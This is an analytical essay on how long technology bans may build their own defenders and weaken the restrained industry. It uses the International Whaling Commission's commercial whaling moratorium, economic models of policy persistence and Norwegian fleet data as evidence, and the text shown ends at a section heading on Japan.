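# How Long Technology Bans Create Defenders and Weaken the Industries They Restrain

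## What does it mean for a ban to create its own defenders?

A moratorium is a ban that a government or treaty body adopts as temporary, with or without a fixed end date. In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the treaty body that regulates whaling, adopted one for commercial whaling. Its members set catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season and promised to review the decision by 1990. The limits are still zero. Antigua and Barbuda and four co-sponsors proposed a path back to commercial whaling at the IWC's 2026 meeting in Hobart, Tasmania. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that the proposal was withdrawn on the last day and the 40-year-old ban stayed in force.

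A pause on whaling could last four decades because whales still need it, or because people no longer want whales killed. It could also last because a long ban changes who has the power to end it, by strengthening the groups that gain from the ban and weakening the industry it restrains. That explanation would apply to bans on other technologies too.

Creating defenders and weakening the industry would both make a ban harder to end than to impose. When the ban is voted in, the industry still has its ships or factories, its payroll and its friends in government, while many of the people who will later profit from the ban have not yet started their businesses or taken their jobs. The ban's supporters therefore have to win when their opponents are strongest. Twenty years later, anyone who wants to lift the ban has fewer firms and workers to call on, and less to offer them, because the industry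 would have to rebuild before it earned anything. By then, the ban's defenders have salaries, members and routines that depend on it, or at least fit around it.

A ban could create defenders without weakening the industry it restrains, or the reverse. If the defenders grow but the industry stays healthy, perhaps because it has other products to sell, the ban's future remains contested. If the industry withers and no defenders appear, the ban may survive out of indifference, and one determined investor might persuade a government to drop it. When both happen, they reinforce each other. As the ban looks more permanent, people spend less on keeping an idle industry ready, and it becomes safer to invest in whatever has replaced it.

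### Policy feedback

Political scientists call the general process policy feedback. Once adopted, a policy changes the interests and strength of the groups that later decide its fate. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". The idea became a research programme around 1990, when Theda Skocpol, Paul Pierson and others began to treat policies as causes of politics as well as results of it.

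The American state pension, Social Security, is the usual example of a policy that creates its own defenders. Congress enacted it in 1935, but during the Second World War it still had no strong body of pensioners behind it, so the officials who ran it did much of the work of protecting it from cuts. As payments reached more retired people, more of them stood to lose from cuts. The retirees' lobby AARP grew alongside the programme and later fought over its reform. A politician who wants to cut Social Security today faces opposition from a group of voters and an organisation that the programme helped to create.

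Feedback can also damage a policy, so the theory does not guarantee that a policy will gain support as it ages. US pensions for Union veterans of the Civil War swelled the membership of the Grand Army of the Republic, a veterans' lobby that pressed for more. But the pensions also became tied to party patronage, which weakened support for them and for a broader system of old-age pensions.

Eric Patashnik of Brown University studies what happens to American reforms after they pass. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he said that durable policies build coalitions with a stake in them and lead firms to make investments that are hard to reverse. He said they also tend to weaken and divide their opponents. This is very close to the claim about bans, but the evidence for it comes from domestic laws, many of which hand out money.

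A ban, such as one on whaling, hands out no money, so on Patashnik's reasoning it ought to be fragile. Patashnik and Kent Weaver of Georgetown University expect trouble for policies that spread their benefits thinly while imposing large short-term losses on particular groups, as most technology bans do. But unlike a pension scheme, a ban directly affects its opponents, and if the losing industry shrinks before it can regroup, the expected trouble may never come. So the industry's decline probably has to explain more of why bans last than it does in the research on pensions.

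### The whaling rules

The governments that founded the IWC in 1946 meant it to serve whalers. Their treaty's stated aim was to conserve whale stocks and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry" (Centre for International Law, *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, 1946). Each member has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but changes to the Schedule, the binding rules on seasons and catch limits, need three-quarters of the members voting.

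That threshold at first protected whaling. In July 1981 a proposed ban won 16 votes to eight, with three abstentions (Reuters, 1981), but a two-thirds majority was not enough. A year later the ban passed by 25 to seven with five abstentions, or 78% of the votes cast. Congressional staff who followed the meeting attributed the victory to new members, doubts about the whale data and disciplined tactics, in a report printed in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982). Eighteen countries had joined since 1980, most of them sympathetic to the ban. Its supporters also made concessions to the whalers, accepting catch limits for 1983 only about 2,000 whales below the existing 14,000 and giving the industry three years to wind down.

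The new paragraph, in the International Whaling Commission's (IWC) *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, sets commercial catch limits for all stocks at zero. It also commits the IWC to comprehensively assess the ban's effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to consider other limits. The ban has no expiry date; the Netherlands proposed a ten-year limit but withdrew it. A circular sent to governments that August, the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1982), adds the words "until the Commission decides otherwise". Under either wording, the zero limits remain until three-quarters of those voting agree on different ones.

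The congressional staff also noticed that zero quotas were harder to overturn than a declared moratorium, because whalers would need a separate three-quarters vote for each whale stock. So some of the ban's durability came from its drafting and existed from the first day, before the ban had strengthened or weakened anyone.

Members can escape the ban in several ways. A government that objects to a Schedule change within a set period, initially 90 days, is not bound by it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the ban, and Norway still hunts under its objection, though Japan later withdrew its own. Any government may also license its nationals to kill whales for science, in whatever numbers it thinks fit, and Japan used this research whaling exemption from 1987 to 2019. Aboriginal communities in Greenland, Alaska, Russia and St Vincent and the Grenadines hunt under separate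 subsistence limits, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). Finally, a member can leave, as Japan, the ban's most persistent opponent, did in 2019. It returned to commercial whaling in its own waters but can no longer vote to end the ban.

*After Withdrawal from the IWC* (2019), a study of Japanese whaling towns, reports that Japan's delegation at first assumed the ban would end in 1990. The delegation had some basis for this, because the 1982 wording implied that better science might allow limits above zero for some stocks, as the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* explains. The promised review did lead the IWC to accept a procedure for calculating such limits in 1994, but the ban did not end as the whalers expected. By 2007 the obstacle was more political than scientific. Members had made use of the procedure depend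 on a scheme of inspection and observation, and that year they recognised that the negotiations had reached an impasse, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

### Who gains and what the industry loses

A defender here means a group that gains from a ban or is committed to it, and that acts politically to keep it. A firm that profits from the ban but never lobbies is not a defender. Three kinds of groups are most likely to become defenders.

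Campaign groups can gain a lasting role from a ban. The marine conservation group OceanCare has had observer status at the IWC since 1992 and experts in its Scientific Committee since 2015 (*IWC meeting strengthens whaling moratorium*). Competing industries sell either a substitute for the banned product or something the ban protects. For whaling, the main competing industry is whale watching, which has helped to raise the value of live whales in public opinion and tourism policy, according to Eurofish Magazine's *Whales face various environmental pressures* (2026).

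The third candidate is a treaty's secretariat, the permanent staff that runs its meetings, records, budget and inspections. Conservation now makes up a good deal of the business of the International Whaling Commission (IWC). In its report to the United Nations, the IWC (2025) describes coordinating and funding conservation work for many species and maintaining scientific databases. Officials who do this work might well prefer the ban to continue, but that would not mean they take political action to defend it. At the 2024 meeting, the IWC's European Union members stressed that the secretariat must stay neutral.

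A restrained industry can lose equipment, skills and lobbying strength. Much of its equipment consists of specific assets, which are worth much less in any use other than the one they were made for. One example is a factory ship, on which crews cut up whales at sea. Many of its skills are tacit knowledge, know-how that written records do not fully capture, so they can disappear when practitioners retire. The Japanese town of Taiji had over 1,000 whalers at the start of the 19th century and six in 2018, although overhunting and a disaster at sea had ended its large-scale hunt long before the moratorium.

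Lobbying strength is harder to measure, and the Japanese case shows that a powerful patron can matter more than an industry's size. In 1982 whaling companies had representatives on Japan's 35-person delegation, the largest at the meeting. By 2019 only about 40 people worked as coastal whalers, and many of those involved privately feared that the industry had become too small to revive. Yet the Japanese government left the IWC partly on their behalf. *After Withdrawal from the IWC* points to the friendship between Taiji's mayor and a secretary general of the ruling party whose life's work was the return of commercial whaling.

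### What would count against the claim

A serious objection to blaming or crediting the moratorium for the end of whaling is that the industry was already dying. Whalers took nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s, and by 1982 the commercial limits allowed about 14,000. Those figures compare actual catches with permitted ones, but they suggest that most of the contraction came before the vote. That summer, congressional staff were already writing of "a dying industry", and Spain and Chile had committed to phasing out their whaling. The moratorium's effect is only the difference between what happened next and the decline that would have happened without it.

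One way to estimate that difference is to look at whalers the ban does not bind. Norway sets its own quotas, and its whalers have often caught fewer whales than the quotas allow, which Eurofish Magazine links to market demand and fleet economics. In Iceland, which also whales under an objection, major operators have stayed in port for consecutive summers despite having permits. Weak demand evidently limits whaling even where it is legal. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Icelandic whaling depends on export conditions, and restrictions elsewhere can shrink its market.

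A ban might also survive through its voting rule alone. A three-quarters requirement protects whatever is already in place, which was whaling in 1981 and has been the moratorium ever since. In principle the ban could last indefinitely without gaining any new defenders, provided its original supporters kept a blocking minority, meaning enough votes to prevent repeal. One test is whether the ban would have survived under simple majority rule, and the result depends on the year. In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution that called the ban "no longer necessary", as Herro reported in *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*, so at that point the ban depended on the three-quarters rule. In 2018 Japan's proposal to bring back commercial whaling lost by 41 to 27, DiLorenzo reported for the Associated Press, so it would have failed under simple majority rule too. In 2024 a resolution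 on commercial whaling, which the European Union proposed in response to the expansion of Japan's hunt, passed by 37 to 12, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*.

The 2006 vote also fits the claim poorly. If bans steadily build support, this one should have been safer after 20 years in force than at its adoption, but it was less safe. Antigua and Barbuda and St Lucia also changed sides, voting for the ban in 1982 but sponsoring the 2026 proposal that might have opened the way to ending it.

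Many of the whaling moratorium's defenders were active before it existed. In 1972, the United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to whaling, and campaigners had worked for years before they won the moratorium in 1982. A ban does not create the groups that brought it about. To support the claim that a ban creates its own defenders, the evidence has to show that such groups grew because of the ban, or that new ones appeared that could not have existed without it.

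Finally, looking only at bans that lasted makes bans seem more durable than they are. Patashnik argues that government programmes seem immortal for the same reason, because people remember Social Security and forget the programmes that Congress ended. Patashnik cites work by the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that about 15% of American programmes end within 20 years and that the risk is highest in the first decade. Those are spending programmes, so the same rates may not apply to bans. But the selection problem does, so any test of the claim needs to include bans that governments lifted as well as bans that lasted.

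## Why would a ban shift political strength, and when would it not?

A ban strengthens its own side only if adopting it changes something that would otherwise have stayed the same. Campaigners who are strong enough to win a ban may already be strong enough to keep it. Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, argued that a policy's survival can't be fully explained by saying that the groups who benefit from it organise to defend it. If farmers can organise well enough to keep a subsidy, they could presumably have organised to win it, and they would have it today whether or not an earlier government had introduced it.

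The economists Coate and Morris suggested that people invest money to take advantage of a policy, and then have more to lose if it ends.

### Investing in a policy

The model has one firm, two periods and two sectors. The government can adopt a policy, such as a tariff, that makes one sector more profitable. The firm can move between sectors in either period, but it must pay for relocation or new equipment each time. At the start of the second period, a politician decides whether the policy will apply, and the firm can offer a political contribution in return for it. The politician cares about both the country's total wealth and personal gain, so a large enough contribution will buy a policy that makes the country poorer.

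In an invented example, the firm earns 10 per period in the ordinary sector. In the favoured sector it earns 14 with the policy and 5 without it, and each move between sectors costs 3. The policy costs the public 12 per period. The politician will sacrifice two units of public wealth for one unit of personal gain.

Suppose the government does not adopt the policy in the first period, so the firm stays in the ordinary sector. In the second period, the policy would let the firm move and earn 11 after moving costs, instead of 10, so the firm would pay the politician at most 1 for it. But the policy would reduce the country's total wealth by 11, so the politician wants at least 5.5, and the government does not adopt it.

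Now suppose the government does adopt the policy in the first period and the firm moves. In the second period, the firm earns 14 if the policy stays. If the policy ends, the firm pays 3 to move back and earns 10, which leaves 7. It will therefore pay up to 7 to keep the policy. The politician's price has also dropped, to 2.5, because ending the policy would now force the firm into another costly move. Since that price is below 7, the firm pays it and the policy stays.

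The most the firm would pay has risen from 1 to 7, an increase of twice the moving cost, because it has already paid to enter the favoured sector and would have to pay again to leave. If moving were free, the firm would value the policy equally in both cases. Coate and Morris concluded that policies should persist more when people have put more money into them that they cannot recover.

Under a ban, the firm that invests could be a manufacturer that builds a factory to make a substitute, or a tour operator that buys boats for whale watching. But a campaign group that opposes whaling on principle may value the ban as much on the first day as 20 years later, so this mechanism covers only some of a ban's potential defenders.

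The mechanism also depends on what investors expect. If the firm in the example expected the politician to drop the policy in the second period whatever happened, it could earn 18 by moving and then moving back, or 20 by staying where it was. It would stay, and the policy would gain no defender. Governments adopt a moratorium as a temporary measure, so investors would have to doubt that it is temporary before they would build a business that relies on it.

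The fear that a moratorium will outlast its term can stop it from being adopted at all. Coate and Morris showed that a politician may reject a policy that would benefit everyone for one period, because it would then persist and do harm. By the same logic, a government that would accept a two-year pause on a technology might vote against one because it doubts the pause would end on time.

Coate and Morris's main result requires that only the firm lobbies. They assumed that each citizen loses too little from the policy to bother organising. If citizens did organise, they could make counter-offers to the politician, and policies that reduced total wealth would fail. With a ban, the biggest losers are the firms and workers of the restrained industry, who may be very well organised. So the model cannot show that a ban will last unless something also reduces their ability to lobby.

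Defenders may also fail to cooperate. When many firms benefit from a policy, each would prefer the others to pay for the lobbying. Coate and Morris found that this free riding can eliminate the persistence effect, but does not necessarily do so.

### How contraction weakens an industry

Coate and Morris's model can also describe a firm that loses a policy it benefits from. In their example, an international lender offers a government a loan on condition that it suspends the policy for one period. The firm moves away and afterwards would no longer pay enough to get the policy back, so the temporary suspension becomes permanent.

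A temporary ban could work in much the same way. In the invented example, a firm that starts in the favoured sector and loses the policy for one period earns 17 over both periods if it leaves, and 16.5 if it waits and then pays to restore the policy, so it leaves. If it could earn 6 instead of 5 during the period without the policy, waiting would earn it 17.5, and it would stay and restore the policy. An exemption that keeps a few ships working, or a subsidy for idle ones, could therefore preserve an industry's political strength even if the sums are small.

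Most industries shrink gradually. *The Political Economy of Declining Industries* (Brainard and Verdier, 1993) models an industry facing a sudden fall in the world price of its product. Its owners can close capacity, which is costly, or pay politicians for a tariff that keeps domestic prices up. In each of two periods, the industry offers contributions, the government sets the tariff, and the industry then decides how much capacity to close.

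A tariff raises the price of every unit the industry sells. A large industry therefore gains more than a small one from the same increase, and will pay more for it. In a simplified version of the model, where the industry chooses its capacity before the politician sets the tariff, the result is a short formula:

domestic price − world price = *a* × output

Here *a* is how much politicians value contributions relative to public welfare. If *a* is 0.2, an industry that produces 100 units gets a domestic price 20 above the world price. If it produces only 50 units, the domestic price is 10 above the world price.

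The two periods are linked because a high tariff in the first leads the industry to close less capacity, so it enters the second larger and wins more protection. With a low tariff, it closes more capacity and then has less reason to lobby. Brainard and Verdier suggested that this explains a pattern in the tariff negotiations of the 1960s and 1970s. American industries that had more protection before the negotiations kept more of it afterwards, even after researchers accounted for other differences, such as growth rates.

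As the industry shrinks in this model, its lobbying weakens but still wins some protection. If free trade would leave the industry with a capacity of 60, and *a* is again 0.2, lobbying keeps its capacity at 75 permanently.

*Shifting Comparative Advantage and Senescent Industry Collapse* (Cassing and Hillman, 1986) presents an earlier model in which workers leave a declining industry gradually until it abruptly loses its protection and collapses. Cassing and Hillman assumed a curve relating the tariff to the number of workers in the industry, and Brainard and Verdier traced the collapse to a change in the curve's shape at a certain industry size. When Brainard and Verdier instead derived the tariff from a bargain between the industry and a politician, the change of shape disappeared and the industry declined smoothly.

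Adding a fixed cost of lobbying to the model, which the industry must pay each period whatever its size, could bring back a collapse. This cost might cover lobbyists' fees, political contacts and a network for gathering information. Suppose lobbying is worth 30 a year to an industry at first, and its value falls gradually towards 10. If the fixed cost is 5, the industry lobbies forever. If it is 40, the industry never starts. If it is 15, the industry lobbies until the benefit no longer covers the cost. It then stops, so its protection drops to zero and it contracts faster.

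Brainard and Verdier's proof also assumes that an industry that stops paying can never lobby again. That assumption may be too strong, since a company can hire new lobbyists, although rebuilding the contacts might take years. Brainard and Verdier left open whether real industries lose protection smoothly or suddenly, and they knew of no systematic comparison of the two patterns.

### From tariffs to bans

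These are all models of trade protection, so applying them to bans is an extension. An industry under a complete ban produces nothing, so under the tariff formula it would stop lobbying immediately. But real firms would still lobby for the profits they expect after the ban ends. The amount they are willing to pay depends on those profits minus the cost of restarting. It should fall as equipment rusts and skilled workers retire, but it could rise if demand for the banned product grows in the meantime.

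Coate and Morris's brief remark about policies against new technologies matters for bans. Before a technology is invented, people already live without it, as they would under a ban. They have trained for jobs and built factories on the assumption that it does not exist. When it arrives, they may pay to keep it out, so a ban adopted then would have defenders from the start.

In most bans both sides lobby, so the outcome depends on how their strengths change relative to each other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an industry would pay 100 a year to end a ban and that the ban's defenders would pay 60 a year to keep it. The industry's figure falls by 15% a year and the defenders' figure rises by 5% a year. After one year the industry would pay 85 and the defenders 63. After two years it is 72 against 66, and after three years 61 against 69. The lines cross after about 2.4 years:

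ln(100/60) ÷ ln(1.05/0.85) ≈ 2.4

If the government sided with whoever offered more, it would lift this ban if it reviewed it after two years but keep it if it waited until the third year.

The crossing time is very sensitive to the two rates:

| Yearly change in what the industry would pay | Yearly change in what defenders would pay | Lines cross after |
|---|---|---|
| −15% | +5% | 2.4 years |
| −15% | 0% | 3.1 years |
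| −5% | +5% | 5.1 years |
| −5% | 0% | 10.0 years |
| 0% | +5% | 10.5 years |
| +3% | +5% | 26.6 years |
| +5% | +3% | Never |

If the industry declines by 15% a year, the defenders overtake it within about three years, whether or not they grow. If the industry holds steady, defenders growing at 5% a year need more than a decade to catch up. They never catch up if the value of lifting the ban rises faster than their stake in keeping it.

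The initial gap also matters, but less than one might expect. An industry that would initially pay 1,000, ten times as much, stays ahead for about 13 years at the original rates.

The example leaves out why the ban survives its first two years, when the industry would pay more to end it than the defenders would to keep it. Something else, such as a fixed term or a voting rule, has to protect it during that time. If the industry had to outspend the defenders three to one, as a crude stand-in for the IWC's three-quarters rule, it would need 180 on the first day but have only 100. The ban would be safe from the start, and later changes in strength would only make it safer.

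The example also assumes steady percentage changes for simplicity, but if lobbying has a fixed cost, the industry's line could drop to zero in one year. Governments do not simply side with whoever would pay more, so the example is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting how long a ban will last.

### Why a declining industry might fight harder

The 15% decline is based on the assumption that an industry loses political strength as it shrinks. Trade policy offers plenty of evidence against this. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2007), in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying*, point out that the most protected sectors in the United States and Europe, including agriculture, textiles, steel and shipbuilding, have been in decline for decades. They summarise their explanation as "losers lobby harder".

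The argument depends on who keeps the gains from lobbying. Suppose it costs 100 to set up a firm. When the industry is booming, an existing firm is worth about 100, because if it were worth more, new firms would enter and bring its value back down. Successful lobbying might raise its value to 110 for a while, but that attracts newcomers, whose competition brings it back to 100. In a slump, the same firm might be worth only 70. If lobbying raises this to 85, nobody will spend 100 to enter, so the firm keeps the whole gain of 15.

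Some direct evidence supports this. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud describe unfinished work on American data in which a fall in demand predicted more lobbying only when combined with a measure of how much of an industry's capital was sunk, and only in some versions of the analysis.

Damania (2002), in *Influence in Decline*, gives a simpler reason. A declining industry has trouble raising revenue through production, so it has more to gain from lobbying to protect its profits. But it wins concessions only if the government is responsive enough to contributions.

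Both explanations concern industries that still have sales. An industry under a complete ban has no revenue to pay lobbyists unless it has other products, an exemption or help from the state. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud also assume that lobbying has no fixed cost, whereas in Brainard and Verdier's model lobbying stops altogether only if there is one. Assuming no fixed cost is a reasonable approximation for a large company that already employs lobbyists for other purposes, but a poor one for a small trade association that exists only to fight the ban.

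The condition of the industry's assets probably matters most. Just after a ban begins, existing firms still have ships or factories that newcomers would have to buy. These firms would keep most of the profit from an early repeal, so they have a strong reason to fight the ban. Twenty years later, the equipment may be scrap and the experienced staff retired. If the ban ended then, newcomers could enter on nearly equal terms and compete the profits away, so the old firms have little reason to spend money seeking repeal.

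So the two predictions may both be right about the same industry at different times. Its lobbying could intensify after the ban, then fade as its specific assets and tacit knowledge lose their value. How quickly it fades would depend on how long those assets last and whether anyone pays to maintain them. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud find a similar pattern when they extend their model to industries where demand has fallen permanently. Firms in these industries lobby and win protection, but some still close each year. If demand keeps falling, then under reasonable assumptions the industry eventually disappears, though later than it would have without protection.

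Their argument also applies to a ban's defenders. If a ban makes a substitute profitable, new firms will enter the substitute industry until the extra profits are gone. Firms in a growing industry may have little reason to lobby for a stricter ban, because newcomers would take the benefit. They have more reason to fight repeal, because those that have already sunk money into the substitute would take the loss themselves. They will therefore probably be fairly quiet while the ban looks safe and become active when someone threatens it.

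### Evidence from close votes

A policy might also last simply because people stop paying attention to it. The best evidence comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who studied more than 800 U.S. state policies that voters had approved or rejected in referendums since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing.

Comparing close votes helps separate the effect of passing a policy from the effect of its popularity. A policy that wins 70% of the vote will probably last longer than one that gets 30%, but perhaps only because more people like it. A policy that gets 50.5% is on average about as popular as one that gets 49.5%. If the narrow winners are much more likely than the narrow losers to be in force decades later, passing them must have made the difference. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

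Narrowly approved policies were 40 percentage points more likely than narrowly rejected ones to be in force 20, 40 and 100 years later, according to *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a Stanford IRISS summary of the research. After a century, just under 80% of the approved policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of the rejected ones. Many of the rejected policies passed in the first few decades after their defeat, but few passed later. Freitas-Groff found similar patterns across policy topics, and in smaller samples of congressional legislation and referendums in other countries.

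Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters became more favourable to policies after they passed, as one would expect if policies generally built their own support. The tests instead favoured an explanation based on fading attention. Under this explanation, interest in an issue is unusually high during a referendum but then returns to normal, and few people care enough to reopen the question, whichever way the vote went. Consistent with this, policies lasted less well if they had received more news coverage before the election or directly affected more people.

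A ban's long life is therefore weak evidence that it has created defenders, since many laws last for decades without creating any. The study has too few cases on any one topic to estimate the persistence of technology bans separately, and a ban that destroys an industry may well differ from the average ballot measure. Still, the default expectation should be that an adopted policy will probably last a long time.

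Fading attention is a less convincing explanation for why the whaling moratorium has lasted. IWC members have fought over the ban repeatedly for four decades, most recently in 2026. In the referendum data, policies that attracted such continuing interest were more likely to change. The moratorium has probably lasted for another reason, such as its voting rule, its defenders or the weakness of the whaling industry.

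### Policies that fail to build support

Other research also suggests that policies don't automatically create groups that support them. Patashnik and Zelizer write in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that policies' capacity to reshape politics is "contingent, conditional, and contested". They repeat political scientist Andrea Campbell's warning that research on policy feedback has its own selection problem, because it has tended to study cases where feedback appeared.

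Some policies spread their benefits too thinly to create strong defenders. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s began as a plan to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed American cities. To get it through Congress, its supporters widened it until 227 congressional districts were eligible, without increasing the total funding. No group received enough to care much about it, and a few years later the government folded it into another funding stream.

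Other reforms leave their opponents' means of influence intact. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks, but Congress did not change its procedures for passing tax bills or the rules on campaign finance. Lobbyists went back to work, and the tax breaks returned. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, by contrast, it also arranged to abolish the agency that had protected them from competition, and deregulation lasted.

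The comparison is useful for bans because both reforms took privileges from organised industries to benefit the general public. Such reforms tend to be fragile, but Patashnik and Zelizer argue that they can last if they change institutions in the public's favour or give some group of providers an income worth protecting. A ban that stops an industry from operating but leaves its ministry, subsidies and trade association in place would be more like the tax reform.

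A policy can also lose the support of people it was meant to help. In 1988 Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, and charged richer pensioners an extra premium of up to $800. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would have to pay the maximum. Support collapsed, even among poorer pensioners who stood to gain the most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

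Passing a policy by a narrow margin may also weaken it. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that a close or bitter vote makes people doubt that the government will stick with its decision, so they put off adapting to it, like the firm that refuses to move because it expects the policy to end. A narrowly adopted ban may therefore fail to attract the investments that would have made it harder to repeal.

Policies that deliver large benefits do not always gain political support. Galvin and Thurston conclude in *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool* that most policies do not generate their own support. Their examples include the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance to millions of Americans. People who bought insurance through the new state marketplaces came to view the law more favourably, but those who gained no insurance became more negative. Some of the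 decline in support came in states that had refused to expand Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Voters there may have blamed the law's creators for their own state's decision.

The American economic stimulus of 2009 cost $787 billion, but much of the money went to things that were hard to notice, such as tax cuts, unemployment benefits and repairs to old pipes. Galvin and Thurston report that almost two-thirds of people surveyed a year later did not believe the stimulus had created jobs.

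Building support through visible benefits would be even harder for most bans. A ban's main benefit is usually a harm that does not happen, and the people it would have hurt often cannot know they were spared.

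## What happened to the whaling industry under the moratorium?

Norway offers the best test of whether the moratorium weakened the whaling industry, because its whalers have been free to hunt for most of the years since 1982. Norway's objection exempted it from the zero catch limits, but the government stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season under strong international criticism, then allowed it again in 1993. The fleet still shrank from 50 boats in 1987 to 11 in 2024. If the moratorium had been the main thing holding whalers back, the fleet should have recovered after 1993, or at least stopped shrinking.

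### Norway's fleet

Norwegians mainly hunt minke whales, which grow to about nine metres, from boats that also fish. Statistics Norway's *Småhvalfangsten*, a table of the country's small-whale catches, gives the number of boats for each year from 1946 to 1987. Brunvoll's *Statistical glance at small-whale catching* gives the figures for 2001, AFP's *Oslo voices concern over shrinking number of whalers* (2012) gives those for 2011, and High North News' *Increased Norwegian Quota for the Minke Whale* (2025) gives those for 2023 and 2024. The 2026 catch figure comes from *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026), a report by the Czech news agency ČTK.

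| Year | Boats | Whales caught | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 350 | 4,178 | none |
| 1958 | 192 | 4,741 | none |
| 1972 | 99 | 2,695 | none |
| 1982 | 80 | 1,963 | – |
| 1983 | 79 | 1,869 | – |
| 1984 | 55 | 804 | – |
| 1987 | 50 | 375 | – |
| 2001 | 33 | 550 | 549 |
| 2011 | 19 | about 530 | 1,286 |
| 2023 | 9 | 507 | 1,000 |
| 2024 | 11 | 415 | 1,157 |
| 2026 | – | 418 | 1,641 |

(Yearly quotas began in 1976. A dash means that these sources give no figure.)

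The 350 boats of 1949 are a misleading starting point, because only 198 went out the following year and the fleet never again came close to 350. A fairer starting point is 1958, when whalers made their largest catch. Measured from then, the fleet shrank at nearly the same rate before the ban as after it, by about 3.6% a year between 1958 and 1982 (from 192 boats to 80) and about 4.1% a year between 1987 and 2024.

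Whaling has also declined less in recent years than the number of boats suggests. Between 2001 and 2024 the fleet lost two-thirds of its boats, but the catch fell by only a quarter. The average boat caught about 17 whales in 2001 and 38 in 2024. The fleet therefore shrank partly because the hunting is now concentrated among fewer, busier crews.

The whaling fleet was stable from 1974 to 1983, at between 79 and 89 boats, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the industry was simply dying. In 1984 the fleet dropped to 55 boats and the catch fell by more than half, two years after the IWC voted for the moratorium but before the zero limits took effect.

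Prices suggest that falling demand did not cause the drop in the catch. Statistics Norway's figures for the weight and value of whale meat sold for food give an average price of about 16 kroner a kilogram in 1983, 20 in 1984 and 26 in 1987. These prices are not adjusted for inflation, but a sudden loss of demand should have lowered them. Limited supply would explain both the rising price and the shrinking catch. Whalers also stopped using "cold" harpoons, which carry no explosive, in 1984, and the change may have slowed them down or raised their costs. But tighter limits on the hunt, set under pressure from the anti-whaling majority at the IWC, seem the more likely reason for such a large drop. If so, the politics that produced the moratorium were already shrinking Norwegian whaling before the ban began.

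### Why Norwegian whaling kept shrinking

After 1993, limits on the hunt no longer held the industry back. The quota rose from 549 whales in 2001 to 1,641 in 2026, when whalers caught only a quarter of it. The government carries unused allowances forward, so the quotas somewhat overstate what it expects whalers to catch in a year. These carried-over allowances explain all of the 2025 increase. Even so, whalers fell well short of the quota in every year since 2001 that the table covers.

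A shortage of whales can't explain why boats have left the hunt since 2001 either. High North News puts the North Atlantic minke population at more than 100,000, based on counts from 2014 to 2019. Depletion may have played a part earlier, since whalers were taking around 4,000 a year in the late 1950s, and in 1985 the IWC classified the stock as protected. The Norwegian government disputed that decision but stopped the hunt while it waited for better estimates.

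Weak demand is a better explanation. The average whale earned its catcher about 57,000 kroner in 1987 and about 49,000 in 2001. The whole catch now sells for between 21 and 28 million kroner a year, or roughly 50,000 to 60,000 kroner per whale. So a whale brings in about as many kroner as it did nearly 40 years ago, while fuel, wages and equipment cost much more.

In 2012, according to AFP, the whalers gave other reasons: overfilled processing plants, expensive fuel, distant hunting grounds and bad weather. Environmentalists blamed falling demand for a meat that poor Norwegians once ate regularly. These explanations overlap, because plants may fill up with unsold meat, and a better price would have covered the fuel for a longer trip.

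Some of the lost demand was foreign, and the moratorium contributed to that loss. Before the ban, Norway exported more than half of its whale products to Japan, according to *Sink or Swim*, WWF and WDCS's 2009 summary of an economic study that the two conservation groups commissioned. The convention on trade in endangered species (CITES) prohibits commercial trade in whales that the IWC protects. Norway registered an exception, which allows it to trade with other countries that have done the same, but it kept its own export ban until early 2001. Norwegian whalers therefore returned to work in 1993 with less than half of their old market. Norway escaped the moratorium's catch limits but not all of its effects, so it is an imperfect example of whaling without a ban.

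Boat owners could easily switch from whaling to fishing. Norway's Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *Whaling* describes boats of 40 to 80 feet with crews of four to eight, and notes that Norwegians have always combined whaling with fishing. The boat, unlike the harpoon gun, can be used for both, so an owner who expects to earn more from fish can skip a whaling season and lose very little. This probably helped Norwegian whaling restart after five years, but it also makes it easy for boats to gradually leave whaling. The whaling statistics leave out what the same boats earned from fish, so it is harder to establish how much better fishing paid.

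Retiring crews may have added to the decline, but they seem to be more a symptom of it than a cause. In 2012 the Norwegian fisheries directorate urged the industry to recruit new participants. If whaling had paid well, it would presumably have attracted them without a recruitment effort.

The fleet shrank despite public money. *Sink or Swim* estimates that the Norwegian government spent $20 million on direct and indirect help for whaling between 1993 and 2009, including fuel tax exemptions and help with transport and storage. The government spent another $10.5 million on inspectors for whaling boats, but scrapped the scheme in 2006 because of the losses it caused the fleet. The measured subsidies came to almost half the value of the whale meat landed through the main fishermen's sales organisation. The report came from two groups that campaign against whaling, so they had reason to count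 generously, although they warned that their figures were incomplete.

The government also spent more than $4.9 million from 1992 on public information, public relations and lobbying for whaling and sealing. Because the state paid for some of the lobbying, the industry could keep its political voice even as its fleet shrank.

### Japan's three branches

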